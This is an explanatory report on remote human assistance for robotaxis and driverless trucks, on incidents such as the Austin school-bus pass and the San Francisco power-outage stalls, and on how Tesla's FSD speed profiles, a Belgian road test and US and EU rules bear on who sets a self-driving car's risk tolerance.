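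A vehicle usually requests help when its software cannot confidently interpret a scene. Aurora's example is an unusual road closure, and Motional's is odd traffic controls in a pick-up area. The triggers change as the software improves. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of Motional's remote interactions in 2022, compared with about 6% now. Waymo's vehicles also request context in ambiguous scenes even when they could confidently proceed without it.

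Suppose the car at the left turn cannot tell whether the delivery van is parked. Waymo's software sends the question to an available helper certified for that type of request. Motional's helpers see the car's exterior camera and sensor feeds, along with its proposed plan. Zoox's helpers can also hear audio from the vehicle's microphones.

The helper may only have to answer yes or no. In harder cases, the helper can mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane, or propose a path, according to a Waymo explanation that Gizmodo quotes.

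The car compares a proposed path with what its sensors detect at that moment. Waymo's letter cites a video in which a car waited to follow a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make room, and the helper proposed that it merge again.

The car keeps working on the problem while it waits. Waymo says its vehicles resolve the vast majority of their questions before a helper replies. If no reply comes, an Aurora truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. If remote help cannot resolve a Motional car's situation, the car stays in a minimal risk condition, and the company may send someone to it.

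A slow answer from a remote helper can be harder for a vehicle to handle than a lost connection. Waymo's vehicles can pull over if they lose contact with the helpers. But Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that a car that has asked for confirmation at a dark traffic light waits until a helper responds. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, argues that the definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard. He considers a system Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches such a condition while it waits for help, and contrasts this with a vehicle that simply pauses.

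### How much a helper may do

Six of the seven companies describe a vehicle that can refuse a helper's input. Tesla also allows direct control.

| Company | Strongest input a helper can give | Protection in the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Information or advice | Follows advice only if it finds a safe way to |
| May Mobility | Suggests or approves a driving choice | Can reject, adjust or delay it |
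| Motional | Approves a plan, suggests a path or directs the car to a stop | Does not proceed if it detects a safety risk |
| Nuro | Limited, structured input | Overrides risky input |
| Tesla | Direct control at up to 10 mph | Limits on speed and acceleration, checks of the connection and vehicle |
| Waymo | Proposes a path, with a 2 mph tool in reserve | Can reject advice |
| Zoox | Suggests a path | Decides whether and how to follow it |

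In its letter, Tesla describes direct control as a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. The helper can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and cannot drive it faster than 10 mph. These limits matter because the helper steers using delayed images. If the images and the returning command took 0.4 seconds in total, the car would travel 0.4 m in that time at 2 mph and 1.8 m at 10 mph.

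Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has a similar tool. If a car has stopped in a lane beside the shoulder of a high-speed road, a specially trained helper in the United States can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training. Under the test Shi and colleagues propose, the tool would count as remote driving if the prompt goes directly to the car's controllers.

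*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on the letters and follow-up questions, finds that every company claimed its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Tesla's published letter supports this less clearly than the others because it describes limits on what helpers can do rather than a vehicle that judges their advice.

### Latency and the time people need

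Latency is the time a message takes to travel between vehicle and helper. The figures below come from Markey's office, and most are for one direction only.

| Company | Typical latency (ms) | Worst case (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, US helpers | 150 | Not given |
| Waymo, helpers abroad | 250 | Not given |
| Nuro | 200 | Not given |
| Motional | 300 to the helper, 80 back | Not given |
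| Zoox | Not given | 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not given | Not given |

Markey's office warns that milliseconds count in a dangerous situation and cites research suggesting that 300 ms of latency can make remote driving dangerous, which is a good reason for Tesla to publish its latency. When the human only gives advice, thinking time matters more. Waymo's helpers abroad add about 0.2 seconds to a round trip, but a complete answer takes several seconds. Wherever the helper is, the scene can change in that time, so the vehicle needs to check that it hasn't before acting on the answer.

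Helpers face their own trade-off between speed and accuracy. Waymo measures helpers' accuracy and how long they take to handle requests, and it withdraws a helper's certificate immediately after a mistake. Motional also tracks how long helpers take to resolve a request. Aurora's helpers work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's get a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work. The companies have not published error rates that would show whether these differences affect accuracy.

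All seven companies also refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help. Waymo argues that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of its driving system because the vehicles resolve most of them alone. That objection is fair, but Waymo also withheld the share of sessions that changed the vehicle's plan, which Markey had asked for as well.

How often vehicles ask for help matters because it affects how many wrong answers they receive. Waymo's fleet drives about four million miles a week. If helpers answered one question per 100 miles and got one answer in 1,000 wrong, the fleet would receive 40 wrong answers a week. At one question per 1,000 miles, it would receive four. A 2025 audit found that Waymo's remote assistance followed industry best practice, but an audit of training and procedures cannot replace data on how often vehicles ask for help and how often the answers are wrong.

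### A false answer in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a remote helper's wrong answer led a Waymo car to pass a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

A school bus had stopped in the right westbound lane of an undivided road, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car travelling east was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the other westbound lane. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car had passed, a helper in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car and the car behind it then drove past the extended stop arms without a crash.

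A check for unsafe paths would not have caught this error. Such a check tests whether the car can follow a path without hitting anything, and the lane ahead may well have been clear. The law requires drivers to stop for a school bus even then, because a child may run out. The helper's answer removed the reason for stopping but did not propose a path that the car could reject. What happened in Austin is therefore compatible with Waymo's promise that its vehicles can reject unsafe path suggestions.

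The wording of the question may have contributed. It combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so "No" could have meant either that it was not a school bus or that the signals were off. The NTSB has not explained what the helper saw or why they answered "No".

Markey's office asks whether the helper had a US driver's licence and whether high latency had made the pictures out of date. Waymo's overseas helpers work in the Philippines and hold local licences, but this helper was in Michigan, so overseas staffing cannot explain this case. Latency is also an unlikely cause. The car had already stopped for the bus, and four other cars went by before the answer came, so a delay of a fraction of a second would hardly have hidden the signals. This case does not show whether helpers abroad are as accurate as those in the United States.

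The NTSB released its account in March 2026 and has not yet published a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. He notes that most reports came from Austin because its school buses carry enforcement cameras, so similar errors elsewhere may have gone unrecorded.

Remote help is only part of the school-bus problem. Waymo recalled its driving software in December 2025 over school-bus incidents. In November 2026, the road safety regulator NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the software update.

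### When hundreds of vehicles ask at once

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 helpers on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. This ratio can work because vehicles normally ask for help at different times. If each answer takes 20 seconds and every helper can answer every question, 70 helpers can give 3.5 answers a second, enough for each vehicle to ask about four times an hour.

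If 900 vehicles asked for help at the same moment and each request took 20 seconds, 70 remote agents would need 900 × 20 / 70 = 257 seconds, or over four minutes, to clear the queue. The 900 requests and the 20 seconds are assumptions, since Waymo publishes neither figure.

A power cut is worse than a single burst of questions because a car may need help again at the next dark traffic light. Suppose 800 vehicles each drive for 60 seconds between questions and wait for every answer. If the helpers together answer 3.5 questions per second, they can serve each vehicle only once every 800 / 3.5 = 229 seconds. Each vehicle therefore drives for 60 seconds and stands still for 169 seconds, including the time the helper takes to answer.

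If the vehicles asked at only half of the dark lights, they would drive for 120 seconds between questions and wait for 109 seconds. If they asked at a quarter of the lights, demand would fall below the helpers' capacity and most of the queue would disappear. Once the helpers are overloaded, a small change in how readily vehicles ask can have a large effect. Because cities share the same helpers, a power cut in one city could also delay answers in another.

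### The San Francisco power outage

A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo reports that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable problems at dark traffic lights for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., around sunset, the vehicles' requests for confirmation rose far above the usual volume and answers slowed. Some cars stood at junctions while they waited. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

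The fleet recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, and more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis in a summary of a city hearing, but that figure counts stops, and some vehicles stopped more than once. SFCTA also reports that people had to retrieve vehicles manually at least 63 times.

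Waymo's count of these stops includes cars held up by congestion and by other drivers' erratic behaviour, so slow remote help did not cause all of them. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, fewer than a quarter of the crossings would have involved a two-minute wait.

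The mobile network may also have slowed the answers. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut knocked out cellular networks, and a Waymo spokesperson quoted by Lightsource blamed local connectivity for some delays. In its later filing, Waymo attributed the slow responses to the number of requests. That explanation has the best support because Waymo repeated it at the hearing and changed its system accordingly. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

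At least three Waymo vehicles also directly hindered emergency services, SFCTA reports. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, one of them at the substation. Like the queue for remote assistance, Waymo's hotline for first responders was overloaded, which delayed city staff trying to deal with the vehicles. Mary Ellen Carroll, the city's emergency management director, testified that staff called the hotline 31 times and that one person spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

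Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. After the outage, it added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals and a way to mark a region as blacked out. A Waymo director said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that cars in a marked region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals. The change saves time because each car relies more on its own driving system at the junction.

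### The Fourth of July disruption

Waymo vehicles blocked traffic in San Francisco again on 4 July 2026, but public accounts do not attribute this to slow remote help. KQED's *Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that more than 30 got stuck in the only parking area for the fireworks show. The mayor wrote that others stopped in travel lanes and trapped shuttle buses.

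Dave Guingona, a driver who spent two hours in the traffic, described people getting out of their cars to yell at the empty vehicles. Gazetteer SF repeats his account and adds that tow trucks removed several Waymos with dead batteries. KTVU's *Gridlock, fog frustrate many in San Francisco on July 4* reports that a passenger, Rose Peterson, filmed her robotaxi driving through a lit firework. Remote help can prevent that kind of mistake only if the software detects a reason to request it in time.

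Crowds and road closures also contributed. Barmann (2026), in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*, reports that more people than expected came into the city, many by car. Waymo blamed unplanned road closures, though Underscore SF notes that the city had announced many of them weeks ahead. Helpers may also have been overloaded that night, but showing this would require a log of when each vehicle asked for help and when it received an answer.

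### How much doubt should trigger a question

How unsure a vehicle must be before it asks for help is another risk setting. With a lower threshold, the vehicle acts on a wrong reading of the scene less often, but it spends more time waiting and takes up helpers' time that other vehicles may need.

Let *q* be the probability that the vehicle's own reading is wrong, *h* the probability that the helper is wrong, *w* the cost of waiting and *L* the loss from acting on a wrong reading. Acting alone has an expected cost of *qL*, and asking costs *w* + *hL*. The vehicle should ask when

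*q* > *h* + *w*/*L*

Suppose a wrong reading is as bad as 10,000 seconds of delay, and helpers are wrong once in 1,000 answers. If an answer takes 20 seconds, the vehicle should ask for help when its own chance of error exceeds 0.3%, which is the helper's 0.1% error rate plus 0.2% for the delay. With the 169-second wait from the power-cut example, the threshold rises to about 1.8%.

This calculation leaves out other road users. A car that blocks an ambulance does much more harm per second than one waiting in an empty street, and every question also makes other vehicles wait longer. Both effects favour asking less during an overload. But the result also means that vehicles would proceed despite six times as much uncertainty just when the streets are unusually chaotic. If that much risk is unacceptable, the company has to take vehicles off the road before the queue forms.

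Designers can also change what happens after a vehicle asks.

| Design | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for an answer by default | The car does not act on a doubtful reading | Blocks the road when answers are slow |
| Keep working on the problem while waiting | Many questions need no answer | The car may resolve its doubt wrongly |
| Get a second helper's answer | Can catch one person's slip | Doubles the work, and both may misread the same picture |
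| Compare the answer with the car's own estimate | Adds work only when they conflict | Fails if the car makes the same mistake |
| Tell the whole fleet about a regional problem | One decision replaces many questions | One mistake affects many cars |
| Put fewer vehicles on the road | Keeps answers fast | Passengers lose service |

Zoox already does the last of these. It monitors how busy its helpers are and can reduce the number of available robotaxis, bring in more helpers or transfer sessions to another centre. The companies' letters contain no test results comparing the designs, so the case for each rests mainly on reasoning and on the two Waymo failures.

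A second answer would have been most useful in Austin. Suppose a car estimates a 70% chance that a bus's signals are active, and helpers answer such questions correctly 99% of the time. After one "No", that probability falls to 2.3%, which is still high when children may be crossing. A second, independent "No" lowers it to about 0.02%. The improvement could be much smaller if both helpers see the same unclear picture or misunderstand the same question.

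The car should request a second answer only when the first contradicts its own estimate and would allow a more dangerous action, because asking two people every time would make an overload worse. If a helper says the bus's signals are active, the car can stay where it is. If the helper says they are off but the car's cameras appear to show flashing lights, the car should keep waiting and ask someone else whether the stop arm is out. The NTSB has not published the Austin car's own estimate, so nobody outside the investigation can tell whether this rule would have stopped the car.

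Waiting by default works well when a car is behind a stop line and expects an answer within seconds. The wait needs a deadline, because a queue of help requests can prolong it until the car blocks the road. If the deadline passes at a dark traffic light, the car could treat the junction as a four-way stop when its sensors have a clear view, or otherwise pull over out of the traffic lane. A car beside a school bus should never treat an expired deadline as permission to pass.

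## Who may set the risk tolerance, and within what limits

A car that covers 5 km at 35 km/h instead of 30 saves 86 seconds. Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so a collision at 35 km/h involves 36% more energy than one at 30. The passenger gets the time savings, but pedestrians and cyclists bear most of the added danger.

The extra speed also makes a collision more likely. Suppose a child steps out 13 m ahead, and the car takes one second to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². From 30 km/h it stops in 12.7 m, just short of the child. From 35 km/h it hits the child at 23 km/h. The child did not choose how much risk to accept, and the speed limit is one of the few ways people outside the car can influence that choice.

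### Tesla's speed profiles

The best-documented commercial example of a risk setting is in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a Level 2 feature that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. In 2021, Tesla offered three FSD driving styles called Chill, Average and Assertive. InsideEVs reported that the last two allowed rolling stops, in which the car passes a stop sign slowly without halting. That is illegal, and in early 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 US cars to remove the function.

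Later versions let the driver set style and speed separately. In an older edition of *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of Tesla's owner's manual, the driver chooses a Chill, Standard or Hurry profile and sets a "Max Speed Offset", the percentage by which the car may exceed the detected limit. Version 14, released in October 2025, merged the two settings. According to the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*, a more assertive profile now brings a higher maximum speed, and the scroll wheel now adjusts the profile instead of the speed offset.

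The newer manual from Tesla defines five profiles:

| Profile | Speed | Lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Sloth | Under the speed limit | Not specified |
| Chill | Not specified | Slower lanes, minimal lane changes |
| Standard | Normal, adjusted to the flow of traffic | Not specified |
| Hurry | Faster | More frequent lane changes |
| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry | More frequent lane changes than Hurry |

The manual mentions the speed limit only in its definition of Sloth, so a driver who picks Hurry cannot tell from it how far above the limit the car may go. Sloth is the default, but the car keeps the driver's last choice for the next trip.

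In August 2026, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, largely ruled out bringing back the maximum-speed setting. He called it an "anti pattern", a design that looks helpful but works badly, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026), a Chinese news report. He also repeated that Tesla is working to adapt FSD to each driver's preferences. One argument for his view is that no single offset suits every road, and a driver who sets a high one for the motorway may forget to lower it near a school. But the software can still choose any speed below the maximum.

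Owners object that they no longer control the car's speed but remain responsible for it, since the driver pays the fine if the car speeds. A writer for Electrek used to let the car drive 10 km/h over the limit, and now finds the Sloth and Chill profiles too slow but Standard sometimes too fast. Magid, in *Tesla’s FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed*, worries about danger and speeding tickets in two of the four profiles he tried, and did not try Mad Max. Some owners quoted by 凤凰网 say that updates change how a profile drives, with Standard going too fast and Mad Max sometimes staying below the limit.

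Tesla's release notes likewise make the driver responsible for speed at all times. The driver can brake or take over, and some owners say they often do so because the speed is wrong. This relies on the driver to notice the problem, whereas a numerical limit would prevent it.

The US safety regulator NHTSA is also investigating FSD's compliance with traffic law more broadly. It opened the investigation, which covers 2.9 million vehicles, in October 2025 after 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes, according to EVXL's *Tesla FSD Testing Begins in Europe Next Month* (2026).

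### The Belgian road test

In July 2026, Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, tested FSD on streets with low speed limits. The group drove a Tesla Model 3 for about 400 km over three dry days and filmed both the screen and the road. *Tesla FSD* (Machnig, 2026) reports that the car ran in "standard mode" with the speed offset at 0% and the function for matching traffic speed switched off. Tesla does not offer the Sloth to Mad Max profiles in Europe, according to Claims Journal (2026), so the test provides no evidence about Hurry or Mad Max.

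In Brussels, the group selected 29 places where a 30 km/h section interrupts a 50 km/h road, mostly near schools, and made 59 passes through them. The car exceeded the limit in 16 of the 29 sections (55%), at an average of 44 km/h. In the earlier example, a car at 44 km/h would hit the child at 42 km/h, because it would barely have begun to brake.

Most of the failures came after the car had recognized the sign. The screen briefly showed the correct limit at 15 of 21 zone signs, but the car adopted it as the maximum speed at only three. In some cases the display switched from 50 to 30 km/h and returned to 50 a third of a second later. To check whether the signs were the problem, the group drove seven of the routes in a Citroën C3, whose ordinary sign recognition read all seven signs correctly. The Tesla displayed 30 km/h at one of those seven.

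The car also broke the 20 km/h limit in five of 12 residential streets where children may play on the road. In Belgian cycle streets, where cars may not overtake cyclists, it tried to pass the same cyclist four times within 600 m, and the test driver stopped it each time. According to Machnig, this is because Belgium's approval builds on the Dutch one, and Dutch cycle streets have neither Belgium's 30 km/h limit nor its ban on overtaking.

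Johanna.be is an advocacy group and chose sections that it expected to be difficult, so 55% is not an estimate for all 30 km/h streets. Even for streets like these, a result of 16 out of 29 means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 72%. But the videos and the comparison with the Citroën make the basic fault hard to dispute. Johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026) also describes the car as generally cautious and courteous towards pedestrians and cyclists.

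The Flemish transport ministry, which approved FSD in Belgium, replied that the driver "remains 100% responsible", according to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026). The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, said it would consider the report in its monitoring. The ministry's answer is weak because the screen showed the wrong limit in about 90% of the Brussels sections, so a driver could correct the car only by noticing a sign and trusting it over the display.

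### Robotaxis and school zones

In a robotaxi, the company sets the driving style, and there is no supervising driver to blame. The company also earns more when its cars drive faster, because each one can complete more paid trips.

School zones are a hard test of that choice because many of their limits apply only at certain times. In October 2026, NHTSA was reviewing a petition about robotaxis in school zones. The review does not mean that the agency accepts the petition's allegations. NHTSA can deny the petition or grant it, which would start a formal proceeding.

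In a 100-day Australian trial described by the University of Queensland (2026), a supervised car running FSD had trouble with time-restricted speed limits, such as those in school zones. The trial cannot establish how any robotaxi behaves, because robotaxis use different software and often different sensors and maps.

### Riders, manufacturers or public rules

Riders have a claim to choose because only they know whether they are late, ill or frightened. In a supervised car they are also legally responsible, and it seems unfair to fine people for a speed they could not set. These are good reasons to let a driver slow the car down, but they give weak support for letting it go faster than the law allows, because a fine does not undo an injury.

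Manufacturers can see what a setting does across millions of trips and quickly correct a bad one. Few riders would know how many seconds behind the next vehicle to follow or what probability of collision to accept. However, manufacturers also want their vehicles to feel quick, and they can change everyone's risk with an update that outsiders cannot inspect.

Of the three options, only public rules give people outside the car a say, but they are slow to change and may fit new technology badly. Tesla argues in *Article 39*, its safety case to European regulators, that a neural network that continuously weighs probabilities is incompatible with traditional deterministic rules. That may be true of rules about how software must reach a decision. But a speed limit restricts only what the car does, which engineers can check regardless of how the software decides.

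Tesla's stronger argument is that restrictions can make a safe system so inconvenient that people stop using it. Suppose driving by hand has a collision risk of 1, and the automated car has a risk of 0.6 when it must obey the limit and 0.8 when it may exceed it. If people use the strict version for 30% of their driving and the lenient one for 60%, the average risk is 0.88 in both cases. If they used the strict version for less than 30%, it would cause more total harm than the lenient one.

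The 0.6 figure matches Tesla's estimate for local streets, where it reports 40% fewer major collisions with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Tesla acknowledges that the comparison does not control for traffic density, weather or time of day, and that drivers may choose when to switch FSD on. The other numbers are invented, and a regulator would need to replace them with measured values before accepting the argument.

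The most defensible arrangement is for public rules to set a minimum safety standard, manufacturers to decide which options meet it, and riders to choose among those options.

### Does matching traffic make speeding safer?

Tesla asked European regulators to let FSD exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases so that it can keep up with surrounding traffic. The reasoning is plausible on a fast road. If traffic flows at 60 km/h and one car drives at 50, every driver behind it closes in at 10 km/h and has to brake or overtake. The detected limit can also be wrong, and a car that slows sharply for a misread sign is a hazard.

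As evidence, Tesla took 708 random samples from its European test fleet in which the car was exceeding the detected speed limit and another vehicle was ahead or behind. In 98% of the 680 samples that remained after excluding low speeds, the car drove no faster than the median speed of the surrounding traffic.

This supports the claim that FSD seldom outpaces other cars, but not that speeding is safe. Every sample involved speeding, so the study cannot show how often it happens, and it did not compare collisions at different speeds. The result also partly follows from the setup, because a car following one other vehicle cannot go faster than it for long without hitting it. Almost any system that avoids collisions would score well in that situation.

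Matching traffic reduces differences in speed between cars, but a pedestrian's injuries depend on the car's speed over the ground. Matching traffic also makes the limit depend on other drivers. If most cars on a road used this rule, they would largely be matching one another, and a few fast drivers could raise the speed of the rest.

In the Belgian test, speeding was most common where there was no traffic to match. On signposted 30 km/h sections with a clear road, the car broke the limit in 59% of cases, at an average of almost 46 km/h. The argument for keeping up with traffic therefore has some merit on a busy motorway without pedestrians, but almost none on a quiet street near a school. If a road's limit is too low, the responsible authority can raise it for everybody.

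### Fixed limits first, preferences second

A planner can combine a rider's preference for urgency with safety in a single score, or it can discard every plan that breaks a limit and use the preference to choose among the rest. The choice of method matters in the left-turn example from the earlier sections.

| Plan | Delay | Estimated collision risk |
|---|---|---|
| Take the short gap now | 0 s | 1 in 10,000 |
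| Wait for the next gap | 8 s | 1 in 10 million |
| Turn right and loop back | 40 s | 1 in 20 million |

Suppose the planner uses one score and counts a collision as a million seconds of delay. The short gap scores 100, the next gap 8.1 and the loop about 40, so the car waits for the next gap, which has the lowest score. If "hurry" makes each second count 20 times as much, the next gap scores about 160 while the short gap still scores 100. The car then takes the short gap, and the passenger's impatience has increased the collision risk a thousandfold.

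With a fixed risk ceiling of one in a million, the planner rules out the short gap before it applies the passenger's preference, so a passenger's urgency cannot restore it. A hurried passenger gets the next gap, and a nervous one can have the loop.

The ceiling has to be acceptable as an everyday level of risk, because a hurried passenger will often be close to it. If a calm profile normally runs at one in 10 million and a hurried one uses the full allowance of one in a million, the hurried profile is ten times as dangerous but still within the limit. A car on the hurried profile may also change lanes more often, so the limits should include a risk budget for the whole trip.

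Fixed limits also depend on the car having the right information. A planner that never exceeds the speed limit will still drive at 50 km/h in a 30 km/h zone if it has the wrong limit. On a city street where a sign and the map show different limits, the car could use the lower one until it has better evidence. Driving 500 m at 30 km/h instead of 50 takes 24 seconds longer. On a motorway, where a reading of 30 is probably a mistake, the car should not brake hard because of one sign.

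### What a hurried passenger can have

| Aspect of the drive | What "hurry" may change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Take the fastest legal route, including toll roads | Closed roads, bans on through traffic |
| Stopping place | Drop the passenger a short walk away to avoid a queue | No stopping in cycle lanes or fire lanes |
| Lane | Choose the faster lane earlier | The gap required for each lane change |
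| Comfort | Accelerate and corner more briskly on a clear road | Grip limits, following distance |
| Speed | Use the full limit where conditions allow | The limit itself, slower driving near hazards |
| Junctions | Start promptly once the way is clear | Minimum gaps, stop signs, signals |
| Other people | Nothing | Clearance to pedestrians and cyclists, stopping for school buses |

The permitted changes can save a useful amount of time. Accelerating to 50 km/h at 2 m/s² instead of 1 m/s² saves about 3.5 seconds per start, or 35 seconds over ten starts. Most of that saving requires a less comfortable ride, and a better route may save minutes.

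Emergencies are the hardest case for fixed limits. A person rushing a sick child to hospital has a much better reason to hurry than someone late for a meeting, but the car cannot verify either claim, and people without an emergency would soon start using an emergency setting. The car can offer to call an ambulance and head for the nearest hospital. In a supervised car, the driver can also take over and accept responsibility for that decision.

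### What the law requires

The United States has no federal standard for how an automated driving system must behave in traffic. States write the traffic laws and set their own conditions for testing and deployment, while NHTSA can act against safety defects. The agency now plans to define "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles, with tests to measure them. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, wants objective standards so that manufacturers can tell whether a vehicle passes, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). He aims to finish them before President Trump's term ends.

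NHTSA scheduled its first formal request for comments, a step that precedes a proposed rule, for October 2026. The plan covers systems that drive without a human at the controls. It would not cover Tesla's profiles for supervised cars, even though those settings most openly let a person choose a more aggressive drive.

Europe regulates supervised systems directly. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers driver control assistance systems, entered into force in September 2024. Machnig explains that it requires the system to reduce its maximum speed automatically when it detects a lower speed limit. Tesla's FSD does not fully comply with the regulation, so Tesla needs an exemption under an EU procedure for new technology, which requires an equivalent level of safety. According to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*, the Dutch vehicle authority RDW granted provisional approval in April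 2026, and 12 EU countries have since recognised it.

The dispute over EU-wide approval of Tesla's FSD is partly about who may choose the car's speed. According to InsideEVs, Tesla holds that drivers keep the final say because they can intervene whenever they choose. An Estonian official gave a similar reason for allowing FSD despite concerns about speeding, but Sweden did not find it sufficient. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, wants regulators to reject both the speed offset and the traffic-matching function. It argues in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) that the offset is unlawful.

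Tesla has already made concessions. Jakobi reports that it renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving, cut the largest offset above the speed limit from 50% to 10%, and made the offset reset to zero every time the car starts. In a 30 km/h zone, the old maximum allowed 45 km/h, which has 2.25 times the impact energy of driving at the limit. The new maximum allows 33 km/h, which has 1.21 times the energy. The reset also means that a driver must choose to speed on each trip, whereas US cars remember the last profile.

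EU countries may vote on the proposal on 15 December 2026, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). Approval needs at least 15 countries that together have 65% of the EU's population. If the proposal fails, the existing national approvals expire after six months.

### How a regulator could test a profile

A test of a driving profile should record three speeds at every moment: the legal limit, the limit the car has adopted and the speed it drives. If the adopted limit differs from the legal one, the car has identified the limit incorrectly. If the car drives faster than its adopted limit, the profile or the controller is letting it speed. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, already distinguishes the legal limit from the driver's chosen speed, including any offset, in its protocol for driver assistance.

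Average scores can hide errors in the places that matter most. A draft from Euro NCAP (2024) awards points when speed-limit information is correct more than 80% of the time, measured both by distance and by event. On a 20 km route with five school zones of 200 m each, a car that misses all five can still be right for 95% of the distance. A regulator should therefore score school zones, residential streets and cycle streets separately.

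The definition of a pass matters as much. Tesla reports that FSD passed 649 of 652 tests in school zones and 196 of 199 on low-speed residential streets, in six European cities excluding Brussels. A run failed only if Tesla's own safety driver judged it necessary to intervene. Recorded speeds would be better evidence, since a driver may tolerate or miss slight speeding.

A workable procedure would be:

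1. Fix the software version and test every profile on the same routes, from the calmest to the most assertive.
2. Choose some sections at random and others because they are difficult, and keep the routes secret from the manufacturer.
3. Include local rules as well as signs. EU law already has a catalogue of speed-limit signs for each member state, but it would not reveal that Belgium bans overtaking in cycle streets.
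4. Measure speed, accepted gaps, clearance to cyclists and complete stops. Reject any profile that breaks a fixed limit, even if its average results are good.
5. Repeat the tests after any update that changes driving behaviour, because a profile can keep its name and drive differently.

A regulator needs 59 independent passes without a violation to show with 95% confidence that a profile breaks the limit in fewer than 5% of school zones. Johanna.be made that many passes in Brussels, though several repeated the same section. Estimating the rate of rare collisions takes far more driving than any approval test can include, as the earlier calculations showed, so a regulator also needs speed and near-miss data from the fleet after approval, reported separately for each profile.
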